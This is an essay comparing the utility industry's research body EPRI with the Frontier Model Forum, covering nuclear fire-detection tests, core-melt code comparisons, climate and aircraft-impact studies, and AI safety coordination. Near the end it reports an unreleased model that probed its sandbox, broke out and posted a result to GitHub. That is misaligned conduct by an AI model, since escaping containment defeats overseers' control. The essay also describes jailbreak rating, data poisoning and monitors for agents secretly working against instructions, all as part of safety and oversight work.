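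Detectors inside a cabinet gave the earliest warning. In cabinets without forced ventilation, an ordinary ionization detector did better on average than three of the five aspirating systems. All the aspirating systems did better on average than the ordinary detectors when placed out in the room. If a fire developed quickly, the aspirating systems gave little extra warning in either place. Strong ventilation inside a cabinet diluted the smoke and made both kinds less effective. The tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from putting a detector inside the cabinet, which a plant could do with an ordinary one.

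The NRC team also visited three American plants, three Canadian plants and a NASA center that used aspirating detectors. They reviewed cabinet fires through 2009 in EPRI's database and could not confirm the earlier estimates of how many fires smolder first. They used an EPRI method to judge how control room operators would respond. Relying partly on the industry's data and tools to check an industry estimate saved time but made the check less independent. The team also left out the long periods when plants new to the systems had them out of service, which favored the detectors.

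EPRI had the chance to influence the study. It commented on the test plan in 2013 and on the draft report in January 2015. The NRC's licensing office then wanted to give EPRI a longer review, but the research office refused because a public comment period would serve the same purpose. As a compromise, the research office sent EPRI questions to pass on to the utilities, which might have had more evidence from experience. The research office had received no response by the end of March 2015.

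At a public meeting in September 2016, after the industry had tried out the draft method, the NRC responded to concerns about whether the method was complete and whether it needed a panel of experts. The final report came out in December and replaced the interim guidance. One fire-risk analyst, by contrast, criticized the method as too generous, calculating that the detectors could justify at most half the largest credit it allowed.

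EPRI's 2008 report gave an estimate its members wanted before the joint work with the regulator had finished, and the NRC's tests and fire records did not support the optimism behind such estimates. The report does not show bad faith, since nobody had good data then. The NRC and EPRI later returned to the subject together in *Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response for VEW Fire Detection Systems* (2024), which keeps the NRC's 2016 framework and updates the smoldering share with 23 more fires from 2010 to 2014.

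### Two models of a melting core

Experiments could answer much of the question about smoke detectors, but engineers can't melt a full-size reactor core as a test. Instead, they use computer codes that divide the reactor and its containment building into connected volumes and track the water, steam and heat moving between them. For processes too small or complicated to calculate directly, the codes use formulas fitted to experiments.

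The industry models core melts with EPRI's Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP), which grew out of an industry program after Three Mile Island. The NRC uses MELCOR, which Sandia developed separately. Under the 2021 memorandum, the NRC may run MAAP for free, but only to compare it with MELCOR and to check what utilities submit. Nine named NRC employees had permission to use MAAP.

The most revealing comparison of the two codes came from the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactor cores melted after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Engineers planning the cleanup wanted to know where the fuel from Unit 1 had gone. Both codes had reproduced the overall behavior of the damaged reactors, but their results differed on how the fuel left the reactor vessel. In MAAP, nearly the whole core poured out molten in about five seconds, while in MELCOR the release took more than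 an hour and over half of the material was solid. The difference matters because a fast, hot pour could melt through the steel liner of the containment.

EPRI and the US Department of Energy then had analysts run both codes on one simplified version of the Unit 1 accident. NRC staff attended the October 2013 meeting where the analysts discussed the first results. EPRI's *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014) describes the test. Both simulations used the same decay heat, nearly the same mass of fuel and metal, and the same failures. In both, the normal water supply stopped after a minute, a backup cooling system ran only briefly during the first 48 minutes, and a relief valve stuck open after seven hours.

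| | MAAP | MELCOR |
|---|---|---|
| Water falls to the top of the fuel | 3.2 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Fuel begins to produce hydrogen | 3.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Hydrogen produced by 4.1 hours | about 40 kg | about 40 kg |
| Hydrogen produced by 5 hours | about 150 kg | about 400 kg |
| Outermost ring of fuel collapses | 5.9 hours | not within 15 hours |
| Bottom of the reactor vessel fails | 12.6 hours | 14.5 hours |

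The codes' results agreed closely until the core began to lose its shape. Once the fuel is uncovered and hotter than about 1,200 kelvin, its zirconium alloy cladding reacts with steam and releases hydrogen and heat. The reaction can produce up to ten times as much heat as the radioactive decay in the fuel. Metal and fuel then melt, run down the narrow channels between the fuel rods and freeze.

MAAP's developers assumed that this debris fills the channels, and the code treats a channel as blocked once less than about 10 percent of it is open. Steam can then no longer flow up through the damaged part of the core, so the metal there stops producing much hydrogen. The heat stays in the debris, which melts further and spreads sideways. MELCOR's developers assumed that collapsed fuel forms a bed of loose particles, each 1 centimeter across in the core, with gaps that never close completely. In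 the simulation, more than 60 percent of the original flow area stayed open, so steam continued to reach hot metal and carry heat away, which kept the debris cooler and mostly solid.

MELCOR calculated that more than 800 kg of hydrogen formed inside the vessel, about 400 kg more than MAAP did. The core contained about 31 tonnes of zirconium alloy, which could produce at most about 1,400 kg of hydrogen, so more than half of the alloy reacted in MELCOR and roughly a third in MAAP. The extra hydrogen raised the containment pressure by about one atmosphere. The two models' pressures were similar again by 15 hours, partly because the core in MAAP broke out of the vessel earlier and produced more hydrogen outside it.

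The evidence did not clearly favor either code. Both had been tested against similar experiments, all much smaller than a reactor. Engineers had closely examined only one melted full-size core, at Three Mile Island. There, a crust held molten fuel above the plate under the core, roughly as in MAAP. But operators had pumped water back in, which helped keep the crust solid, whereas Unit 1 went without water for many hours. In Sandia experiments that imitated a dry core like Unit 1's, molten metal ran down through the plate and little of it froze, which is some evidence against a blockage. MELCOR's assumption also has a practical justification, because the codes treat each ring of the core as uniform, but a real ring would crumble unevenly and leave some paths open.

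The codes agree closely enough on early timing to help a plant estimate how long its operators have to act before the core is damaged. They are much less reliable on what happens if operators restore the water after the core has broken up. The water could produce a great deal more hydrogen if the debris stays open, as in MELCOR, than if it is blocked, as in MAAP. The very hot steam in MELCOR's simulations could also burst a main steam line, letting radioactive material escape from the reactor without passing through the pool of water that normally traps much of it.

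In *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)*, Andrews, Haskin and Faucett (2017) later tested whether the differences would persist in an accident where operators restored some water, as at Three Mile Island. The NRC also published a comparison of MELCOR with ASTEC, a code from the French nuclear safety institute, on the simplified Fukushima accident.

### What independent checking costs

The detector tests and the code comparison suggest that an industry finding deserves more trust if a regulator with money and staff can repeat the work. If the industry and the regulator still disagree, that shows where the science is uncertain. Without MELCOR, utilities and the NRC might have treated MAAP's blocked channels as a fact about melting cores rather than an assumption.

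Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because separate models can share a mistake. In an international study of Fukushima, most of the models calculated that molten fuel would keep eroding the concrete below Unit 1 for as long as 500 hours. Inspections that began to show the inside of the containment in 2022 did not find erosion on that scale.

The NRC can repeat only a small part of the industry's research because the work takes time and money. Its research office had funds for 197 full-time staff and a budget of about $41.5 million in 2021, according to the Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 14 No. 39*. EPRI's nuclear program spent more than four times that much in 2023. The NRC's work on one kind of smoke-detection equipment took more than five years, and seven years passed between the interim guidance and the report that replaced it.

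The NRC can save money by building tools with EPRI, but its checks on the industry then become less independent. The two bodies jointly developed xLPR, a code that calculates how likely a reactor's pipes are to break. A mistake in it could affect both a utility's calculation and the NRC's check of that calculation. A government tester of AI models would run the same risk if it relied on a developer's own tests. The NRC's access to MAAP is also less secure than its access to MELCOR, because EPRI can revoke the MAAP license.

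## Disputes over EPRI's independence

The NRC sometimes repeats EPRI's research, but most of EPRI's critics cannot, and they cannot read its private reports. They have based their arguments mainly on what EPRI published and who stood to gain from it. Their complaints cover all four parts of its independence, including who funds it and who can check its results.

### Who pays: power lines and low doses of radiation

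In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that Denver children who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near wiring that could carry heavy current, which produces magnetic fields. If the fields caused leukemia, utilities would face lawsuits and the cost of moving or burying their lines. In his 1989 book *Currents of Death*, the journalist Paul Brodeur accused the industry and government agencies of covering up the danger.

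By then EPRI was a major funder of research on whether the magnetic fields from electric power cause cancer, and some of the studies it funded produced findings that went against its members' interests. Stephanie London, John Peters and colleagues at the University of Southern California used EPRI funding to compare Los Angeles children with and without leukemia. They reported in 1991 that living near the heaviest wiring was associated with about twice the risk, but they found no clear link with the fields they measured inside the homes. EPRI also funded David Savitz and Dana Loomis's study of nearly 139,000 men who had worked for five utilities. In 1995 they reported more deaths from brain cancer among the most exposed men, but no similar pattern for leukemia. One of the most reassuring studies of the decade came from the government's National Cancer Institute, which in 1997 found little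 evidence that the fields caused childhood leukemia. EPRI-funded research had helped keep the question open, and it remained open in 2002, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the fields as possibly carcinogenic.

Two studies cannot show how EPRI's money affects results on average. Researchers have measured the effect of industry funding best in medicine, where many companies and public bodies have tested the same treatments. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled these comparisons and found that manufacturer-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report favorable results for the product and 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions. These studies scored no worse on the usual measures of trial quality, so the bias probably came from choices that those measures miss, such as which rival treatment to test against and which results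 to publish.

David Carpenter, a public health scientist who has long argued that power-line fields are dangerous, made a similar comparison for childhood leukemia in 2019. He wrote that almost all recent studies with government or independent funding had found a raised risk, while almost all those with industry support had not. Carpenter knew who had funded each study when he judged it, and his comparison started too late to include the Los Angeles work. It also covered industry funding in general, not just EPRI's. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for EPRI's research as a whole, and it would be hard for nuclear safety, because EPRI is often the only body to have run a given test.

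EPRI's members also have a financial interest in its findings on radiation. Regulators assume that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, with no safe threshold, so plants spend a good deal of money limiting workers' doses. A National Academies committee reviewed the evidence in 2006 and kept that assumption. In 2009 EPRI published its own review, which gave more weight to recent laboratory work on cells and concluded that the usual method may overestimate the risk of doses spread over a long time. The conclusion is scientifically respectable, and some radiation biologists with no ties to the industry agree with it. But because it would save EPRI's members money, readers have some reason to want it from an independent source as well.

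### Who picks the questions: acid rain

Coal plants release sulfur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall hundreds of miles away. By the late 1970s ecologists were blaming acid rain for the loss of fish from lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains, and utilities faced a possible law requiring them to cut emissions. EPRI had already started a large program that included the Sulfate Regional Experiment, which measured sulfates in the air over the eastern United States.

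Ralph Perhac, who managed environmental research at EPRI, argued that something other than rain must explain why certain lakes were acidic. Robert Boyle attacked this position in *Sports Illustrated* in 1981, citing three Adirondack lakes that differed in how well they could neutralize acid. Perhac could have used the same example to support his position, because lakes that receive much the same rain but have different chemistry must differ in some other way. EPRI's own study of three Adirondack lakes, completed in 1986, concluded that natural factors such as soil, along with other human activities, affected the water much more than acid rain did.

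Even if this is true, the utilities could still be responsible. Suppose two lakes receive the same acid rain and only one lies in soil deep enough to neutralize it. The soil explains the difference between the lakes, but the acid in the damaged one came from the rain, and cutting emissions would still help it. Lawrence Baker and colleagues used federal survey data to study where the acid in acidic lakes came from, and reported in *Science* in 1991 that deposition from the air was the main source in three-quarters of them.

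EPRI's scientists asked a sound question and got a sound answer, but they had chosen the question whose answer was most comfortable for coal-burning utilities. Nobody had to order them to choose it, because utility staff sat on the committees that reviewed the program. A scientist proposing to study why lakes differ would have met less resistance there than one proposing to study how much sulfur the members should stop emitting. The same choice of question could account for much of the bias that Lundh and colleagues found in drug trials.

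Congress required the cuts in 1990, with a limit that would reduce utilities' sulfur dioxide emissions to about half their 1980 level. By then, EPRI's environmental staff had come to think that natural science alone would not settle such disputes. They put more effort into models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage emissions cause, and applied these models to a larger problem.

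### Who decides on publication: climate change

The longest account of EPRI's record on climate comes from an opponent of its members. Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz (2017), in *Utilities Knew*, traced what the electricity industry had published on the subject since 1968. They wrote for the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that, according to Reuters' *Watchdog Group*, opposes fossil fuels. Their evidence on EPRI is mostly EPRI's own words:

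| Date | What EPRI's people wrote or told others |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | Cyril Comar, EPRI's head of environmental assessment, told a House subcommittee that if warming became a major concern, burning fossil fuels would be "essentially unacceptable" |
| October 1977 | An internal one-page memo gave a warming of 2 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with other models ranging from 0.7 to 9.6 |
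| Summer 1978 | EPRI Journal reported on two studies that EPRI had funded. The author of one, John Laurmann of Stanford, saw a need to begin moving away from carbon fuels at once, over 50 years, though he thought the warming might prove negligible |
| 1980 | L. A. Sagan of EPRI expected coal use at least to double by 2000 and recommended more research |
| June 1986 | EPRI Journal wrote that the buildup of greenhouse gases might turn out to be the greatest environmental problem of modern times |
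| June 1988 | George Hidy, an EPRI vice president, wrote of a "growing consensus" that the greenhouse effect was real, but called a worldwide shift away from fossil fuels impractical |
| 1997 | An EPRI article predicted that damage to the American economy would be much lower than earlier estimates, with gains for some sectors |

EPRI plainly did not hide the greenhouse problem in its first decade. Its magazine told its members, who burned a great deal of coal, that they might have to give up coal. These warnings were less awkward for EPRI than they look, because many of its members owned or were building reactors, and Comar told the subcommittee that a serious greenhouse effect would be a strong reason to expand nuclear and solar power.

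EPRI also paid for research that it could not have expected to help the coal business. Charles Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography had been measuring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since the late 1950s, and his record is the basic evidence that it is rising. His federal funding ran into trouble in the early 1980s, and EPRI supported him from 1982. Anderson and colleagues quote Keeling recalling this support as an "incredible windfall". His group used it to identify the main sources and sinks of carbon dioxide and published four articles, totaling nearly 200 pages, which other scientists could check. Keeling thought the work would probably never have been finished without EPRI's money.

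The case against EPRI concerns the 1990s. The Edison Electric Institute and several utilities helped found the Global Climate Coalition and took part in a 1991 advertising campaign that attributed warnings of global warming to "Chicken Little". The coalition fought limits on emissions and attacked climate scientists. Meyer, in *It Wasn’t Just Oil Companies Spreading Climate Denial*, reported that an EPRI employee attended its meetings. Chauncey Starr, who remained associated with EPRI until his death in 2007, joined the boards of two organizations that cast doubt on climate science. Anderson and colleagues found Starr's EPRI affiliation on documents that disputed the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

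They also accused EPRI of spreading disinformation about smoking, but the evidence for this is thin. Tobacco companies took an interest in Starr's theory that people accept far greater risks when they choose them, and were pleased when he complained at a 1981 workshop that experts had left out the benefits people get from smoking. Starr, EPRI's founder, attended as its representative, but his complaint shows what he thought about risk and hardly amounts to a campaign by EPRI.

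Emily Williams, Leah Stokes and their colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tried to be more systematic in *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial* (2022). They read 188 documents from 1968 to 2019 and found that the industry's messages generally matched the science before 1980. Utility organizations founded and funded groups that promoted doubt between 1990 and 2000, and argued for delay after 2000. Stokes explained in *Defiant Energy* that some of the documents came from an archive on groups that denied climate change, so those documents could show that denial happened but not how common it was. To measure what was typical, the researchers also randomly sampled articles from the Edison Electric Institute's and EPRI's magazines.

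Williams and colleagues' main conclusions cover the industry's organizations as a group, so it is hard to say how much EPRI's own publications changed. The 1997 article is the EPRI example that Stokes quotes for that decade. Its author disputed how much warming would cost, which is different from denying warming, though a low estimate was welcome to people who burned coal. Meyer wrote that by the early 1990s EPRI had united with the rest of the industry against any effort to understand or stop climate change. The claim about understanding goes too far, because EPRI was still working with Keeling in the 1990s, and Richard Richels, an EPRI economist who built one of its cost models, was a lead author for the IPCC from its 1995 report onward.

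When Meyer asked about the findings, EPRI's spokesperson, Rachel Gantz, did not deny them. She said EPRI examines all risks to the grid, including climate, to help provide clean, reliable and affordable electricity. In 2014 EPRI had told federal regulators that it had been involved in climate research for more than 20 years. The true figure was at least 36, and it is odd that EPRI left out the years that included Keeling's work, the best part of its record.

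EPRI's publicity policy helps explain why the early warnings had so little effect on what the public heard. In 1981 EPRI wrote that it relied mainly on its member utilities to inform the public in their own areas. This arrangement didn't stop scientists from publishing, but it gave nobody at EPRI the job of objecting when a member paid for an advertisement that contradicted EPRI's own magazine.

Some of EPRI's accurate findings were useful to people who wanted to do nothing about emissions. In the other study EPRI reported in 1978, Radian Corporation concluded that US emissions cuts alone could not solve the problem and that an international effort would be necessary. By the late 1980s utility executives were using much the same point to argue that cutting their industry's emissions, about 7 percent of the world's total, would accomplish little.

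### Who can check: the aircraft study

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the trade association NEI asked EPRI to find out whether a hijacked airliner could break into a reactor building. In June 2002 NEI announced preliminary results. CBS News' *Reactors Would Survive Jet Attack* quoted Stephen Floyd of NEI as feeling "very, very confident" that the containment, the concrete shell around the reactor, would hold. Industry experts were to review the report before its public release at the end of the summer.

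The public got only a summary of the study. *NRC Meeting with NEI/EPRI* (2002), the agenda for a closed meeting at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 19 December, lists the results for three kinds of containment and for spent fuel pools as topics for discussion. The next day an NEI press officer emailed the NRC the text that NEI would publish on the 23rd. Most of what outsiders know about the study is in that email and its attachments (Kerekes, 2002, *NEI news release and EPRI analysis*).

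The Department of Energy paid for the analyses, which cost more than $1 million. EPRI hired engineers from two firms, ABS Consulting and ANATECH, and had two outside structural specialists review the modeling during the work. The engineers modeled a Boeing 767-400 at its maximum takeoff weight of 450,000 pounds. Its engines sit about 50 feet apart, so an engine and the fuselage cannot both hit the center of a building. The engineers therefore ran two cases, one for the force of the whole aircraft on the structure and one for whether a single 9,500-pound engine could punch through it.

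The fuel stayed protected in every case. The impact crushed and chipped the concrete of the containment but did not break through. It cracked the walls of the spent fuel pools, but their steel lining kept the water in. It dented a steel storage container without opening it.

Many of the assumptions made the test harder for the buildings. The aircraft carried a full load of fuel, though a real one would have burned some on the way. It struck head-on at the worst point. The engineers also modeled buildings that were weaker than the typical plant, for example in concrete thickness and steel reinforcement.

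The assumption about speed had the opposite effect. The engineers used 350 miles per hour, and the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. The Nuclear Control Institute, an antiproliferation group, used 530 miles per hour in a calculation. At that speed, the same aircraft would carry (530/350)² = 2.3 times as much energy. At 590, one estimate for the second aircraft to hit the World Trade Center, it would carry 2.8 times as much. Edwin Lyman, the institute's president, who later joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, told reporters in June that a 767 could crash through a reactor at the higher speed.

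NEI answered that a pilot could not hit such a small target while flying that fast close to the ground. The summary's justification for assuming 350 miles per hour was that the aircraft that struck the Pentagon flew at roughly that speed. But the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that this aircraft was travelling at about 530 miles per hour, and it hit the building's lowest floors. The Pentagon is much wider than a containment, so this does not prove that a hijacker could hit a reactor at that speed, but it removes the main factual support for the assumption behind the reassuring result. NEI announced in its headline that a crash "would not breach" the structures, without mentioning speed.

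The critics could make this argument only because NEI had published the speed. They could not tell how much margin the buildings had left at 350 miles per hour, so they could not tell whether the higher speed mattered. *Fuzzy Science*, an article in the Charlotte weekly Creative Loafing, complained that nobody could double-check the study without the details. It also mistakenly called EPRI a lobbyist for the nuclear industry. The lobbying body was NEI, but the two were easy to confuse because NEI had commissioned the study, announced its results and defended it.

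The Energy Department's funding did not settle whether the study was independent, because NEI chose the question and the summary gave the study's purpose as validating the industry's confidence that its plants could withstand an impact. An engineer given a different brief might have used the same computer models to find and report the impact speed at which something broke.

However, EPRI did not control the secrecy. A National Academies committee studied the matter for Congress and saw classified material. It wrote in *Implementation Issues*, a chapter of its report, that the NRC had declared EPRI's finished work safeguards information, a category of protected security material. Some of the EPRI analysts who had produced the results then lost access to them. Sandia was studying aircraft impacts for the NRC at the same time, but EPRI could not see its physical tests, which would have helped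 EPRI validate its models. The committee thought both groups would have gained from talking to each other. The NRC, which usually checks EPRI's work, made it harder for others to check that work and for EPRI to do it well.

The committee was also more cautious than NEI. In the public version of its report, the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), it listed factors that determine the effects of a crash, including speed, angle and plant design. It concluded that no general statement about how vulnerable spent fuel storage is to air attack could apply to all American plants. NEI had made such a statement in its summary, based on representative structures.

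*Response by the Authors to the NRC Review* (Alvarez, Beyea, Lyman and colleagues, 2003) made a wider complaint about secrecy, though its target was the NRC. The group had argued that fuel packed tightly in pools could catch fire if the water drained away, and the NRC rejected this on the basis of new calculations that it would not release. The response said that the NRC accepted studies that found no problem and had the others redone until the problem went away. It also argued that a large aircraft at 590 miles per hour might penetrate a pool. The National Academies committee later judged that some of the group's estimates of how much radioactive material would escape should not be dismissed, but the group's first figures for cancer deaths, in the tens of thousands, were too high. After some members used more accurate population figures, the range fell to between 2,000 and 6,000. The original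 calculation was public, so other scientists could make the same correction.

The industry continued to use the 2002 study. The Nuclear Energy Institute cited it in *On Air Attack and Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), while the NRC's commissioners were considering whether to require design changes. Gregory Jaczko wanted the changes, but the other four commissioners seemed unpersuaded. In early 2007 the commission voted 5–0 against requiring plants to defend against air attack. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that insurers had taken the danger more seriously. According to Warren (2007), who runs an antinuclear group in North Carolina, Lochbaum showed that insurers had raised nuclear owners' premiums by 30 percent after the 2001 attacks. The increase is evidence of how worried insurers were about terrorism, but it is little evidence of whether the concrete would hold.

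The NRC later said, based on its own classified research, that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release enough radioactivity to harm the public. This supports EPRI's result, and the NRC had reason to look for mistakes, but the public cannot check either finding.

### Reports that regulators use and outsiders cannot read

The aircraft study is secret for security reasons. Most of EPRI's other private reports are restricted because EPRI sells them, a result of the way it began to sell its program in the 1990s. EPRI now gives some reports away, but others can cost a nonmember thousands of dollars.

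Restricting access to a report is reasonable when it explains how to run a boiler more cheaply, but harder to defend when the NRC relies on it to judge whether a plant is safe, as it does with EPRI's guidelines for inspecting reactor parts. A company that wants the NRC to keep such a document confidential must explain under oath how publication would harm its business, and it normally supplies a second version with the sensitive parts removed. People who live near the plant can then read the conclusion and often the method, but the numbers may be blanked out.

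EPRI defends restricting access to its reports by citing the free-rider problem. That problem is real, but the argument is weaker for safety research than for other work. A utility that uses an EPRI inspection method also needs the NRC's acceptance of the method, training, and support from EPRI's engineers, and it would have reason to pay for those even if a neighboring utility could read the report.

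The aircraft study shows how a private report can become part of a public rule. In 2009 the NRC began to require designers of new reactors to assess what a large airliner would do to them. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 07-13 Revision 7*, the industry's guidance for these assessments, takes its method for calculating damage to structures from the full report that EPRI finished in February 2003. That report is still safeguards information, so designers with clearance can use it and the NRC can check their work against it, but independent engineers without clearance cannot find out whether the method is right.

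In 2003, Alvarez and colleagues had proposed addressing this problem by letting independent reviewers see sensitive analyses under rules that protect the information. Courts and licensing boards already handle secret evidence this way. EPRI's use of two outside reviewers had been a step toward this, but EPRI had engaged them itself, and the public learned their names but not their comments.

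## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The White House had attached no penalty to the commitments, whereas the utilities had founded EPRI under threat of a federal tax and with a year to act.

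According to Anthropic (2023), the founders wanted the forum to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support the use of AI on society's biggest problems. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at any time.

A jointly funded body can do research to find out something no member knew, as EPRI did when it sent cool water through relief valves. It can also coordinate its members by getting them to share what they know or follow the same practice, as EPRI's safety center did with its Notepad messages. EPRI has done a great deal of both, while the FMF has mostly coordinated.

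### Six members and $3 million

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, and it still has six members. According to the FMF's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale to join. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks and publish its guidelines for managing those risks. It must support outside research, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the FMF for at least three years.

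A developer several months behind the leaders could still meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability test for membership, because the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The safety conditions are stricter, and they leave the least careful developers without access to what members learn from one another.

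The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organization, the tax category for business leagues, as is the utilities' trade association. EPRI is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities and scientific bodies, which are allowed to do very little lobbying. Business leagues may lobby freely, but the FMF says it does none. It does answer government requests for comment, and it testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. When the FMF was founded, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a trade organization for shaping regulation and perhaps the first true AI lobby.

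Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has been the Forum's executive director since October 2023. He is overseen by a board with one representative from each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six representatives, four of whom have titles in policy or public affairs. The utility chief executives on EPRI's board could commit their companies' money.

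The founders of the Frontier Model Forum also promised outside advice. The Forum's *Our purpose* page, from the founding period, said that an advisory board would be set up "over the coming months". In 2024 its *Our mission* page still described a future board, which would be global and include members from academia and civil society. Neither the current page nor the annual report mentions one. EPRI did set up an Advisory Council, which had no vote but included seven state regulators. The Forum's stated aim has also changed from advancing "independent research" to advancing "the science".

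The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If the six members paid equal shares, each paid about $500,000 in 2025. The average reactor owner paid about the same nominal amount toward EPRI's valve tests around 1981, when a dollar bought more than three times as much. EPRI's 2025 revenue was about 170 times the FMF's. The FMF's annual report has no staff count, but $3 million probably pays for no more than about a dozen people.

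### What the workstreams produce

The annual report lists four workstreams: biology, cyber, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. By the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one "research update" on frontier AI and nuclear security, a subject added since the annual report.

The biology group brings together staff from member companies and outside biosafety experts about every two months. One of its briefs sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should share only with trusted experts, and those it should keep to itself. Another describes an emerging agreement among members on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The security group has written about how members protect their systems and, more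 recently, about the security of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The cyber group's latest product is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily someone could discover it. A short text that anyone can paste in to get working attacks on many kinds of software would score high on all four, while a trick that takes an expert a week and yields only a textbook explanation would score low.

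Companies now rate the same jailbreak differently and may fix minor ones before serious ones, so a common scale would be useful. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all praised the scale in the announcement, and Anthropic's Sarah Heck called it "a great example of how industry can work together". The scale itself is coordination rather than research, but the FMF next plans to study whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

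### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) clearest contribution to research is money for outside scientists, given through its AI Safety Fund. In October 2023, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the fund at more than $10 million. The annual report puts it at $12 million. The FMF's four founding companies gave money, as did Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropies: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The report does not show how much each gave.

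The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that runs joint projects on public policy, first administered the fund, so the companies that paid for it did not choose the grants directly. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the FMF took over.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 2024 | November 2025 |
| Who ran the fund at the time | Meridian Institute | FMF |
| Recipients | 12, by invitation | 11, from over 100 proposals |
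| Total | $4 million | more than $5.2 million |
| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behavior | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses, many with original photographs or microscope images. Jasper Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert virologists scored an average of 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. The test measures advice, not laboratory skill, so these scores do not prove that a beginner with such a model could grow a dangerous virus. The result was still unwelcome for OpenAI, which had helped pay for the fund, but it was published anyway. EPRI's support for the Los Angeles leukemia study is comparable, except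 that a high score on a dangerous-capability test also advertises the model's abilities.

Another project has been slower to publish. Nemesys Insights, a research company, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone through the stages of a bacterial attack. In December 2025 the dataset and papers were still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would help an attacker. Such a review is sensible, but it means the fund's promise to make results public has exceptions.

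The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second round's projects. Apollo Research, a safety group, is building monitors that use only externally visible behavior to detect agents secretly working against their instructions. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The University of Illinois is testing the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer. The announcement mentions a rigorous review of proposals but does not name the reviewers. The Forum now runs the fund, so the companies whose models the grantees study also control the body that chooses the grantees.

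The AI Safety Fund pays only for work on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule restricts the research more than the FMF's control does, because grantees can find a danger only once the model is in use. EPRI's researchers, by contrast, could draw on members' plants, spare parts and failure records, and its safety center, NSAC, could send a team into a plant within a day.

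The two rounds come to about $9.2 million, roughly what EPRI took in per week in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money, at most about $3 million, will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

### An agreement to share warnings

In 1977 the operators at Davis-Besse learned that a stuck relief valve could mislead them, and the warning never reached Three Mile Island. AI developers could easily repeat this failure, because a jailbreak that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. In March 2025 the FMF's members signed an agreement to exchange information of three kinds:

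- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data used to train a model
- threats, meaning people or methods that could be used to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously

Members have good reason to share information about threats, because a thief who targets one developer will probably try the others. The FMF published a progress update on its sharing of threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026, and a week later a brief on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Members were worried about this practice. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported speculation that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model this way,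 using models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Stopping adversarial distillation protects members' revenue at least as much as it protects the public.

Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share, because a company that reports one may reveal to rivals what its next product can do. Kahn described an incident at OpenAI that shows why these capabilities matter. An unreleased model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which named GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the result. OpenAI paused the model's deployment, built new safeguards and described the incident in a blog post, so competitors could learn of it without any agreement to share information.

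The FMF's annual report does not count the warnings that members have exchanged or list anything that a member must disclose. NSAC, by contrast, could read the reports that reactor owners had to send the NRC. The FMF's agreement also covers only its member companies, although the FMF set out to share information with government and civil society too and hopes to widen the exchange over time. This work is coordination rather than research, but the agreement may still prove the most useful thing the FMF has done, just as Notepad was probably more useful in 1980 than any single experiment.

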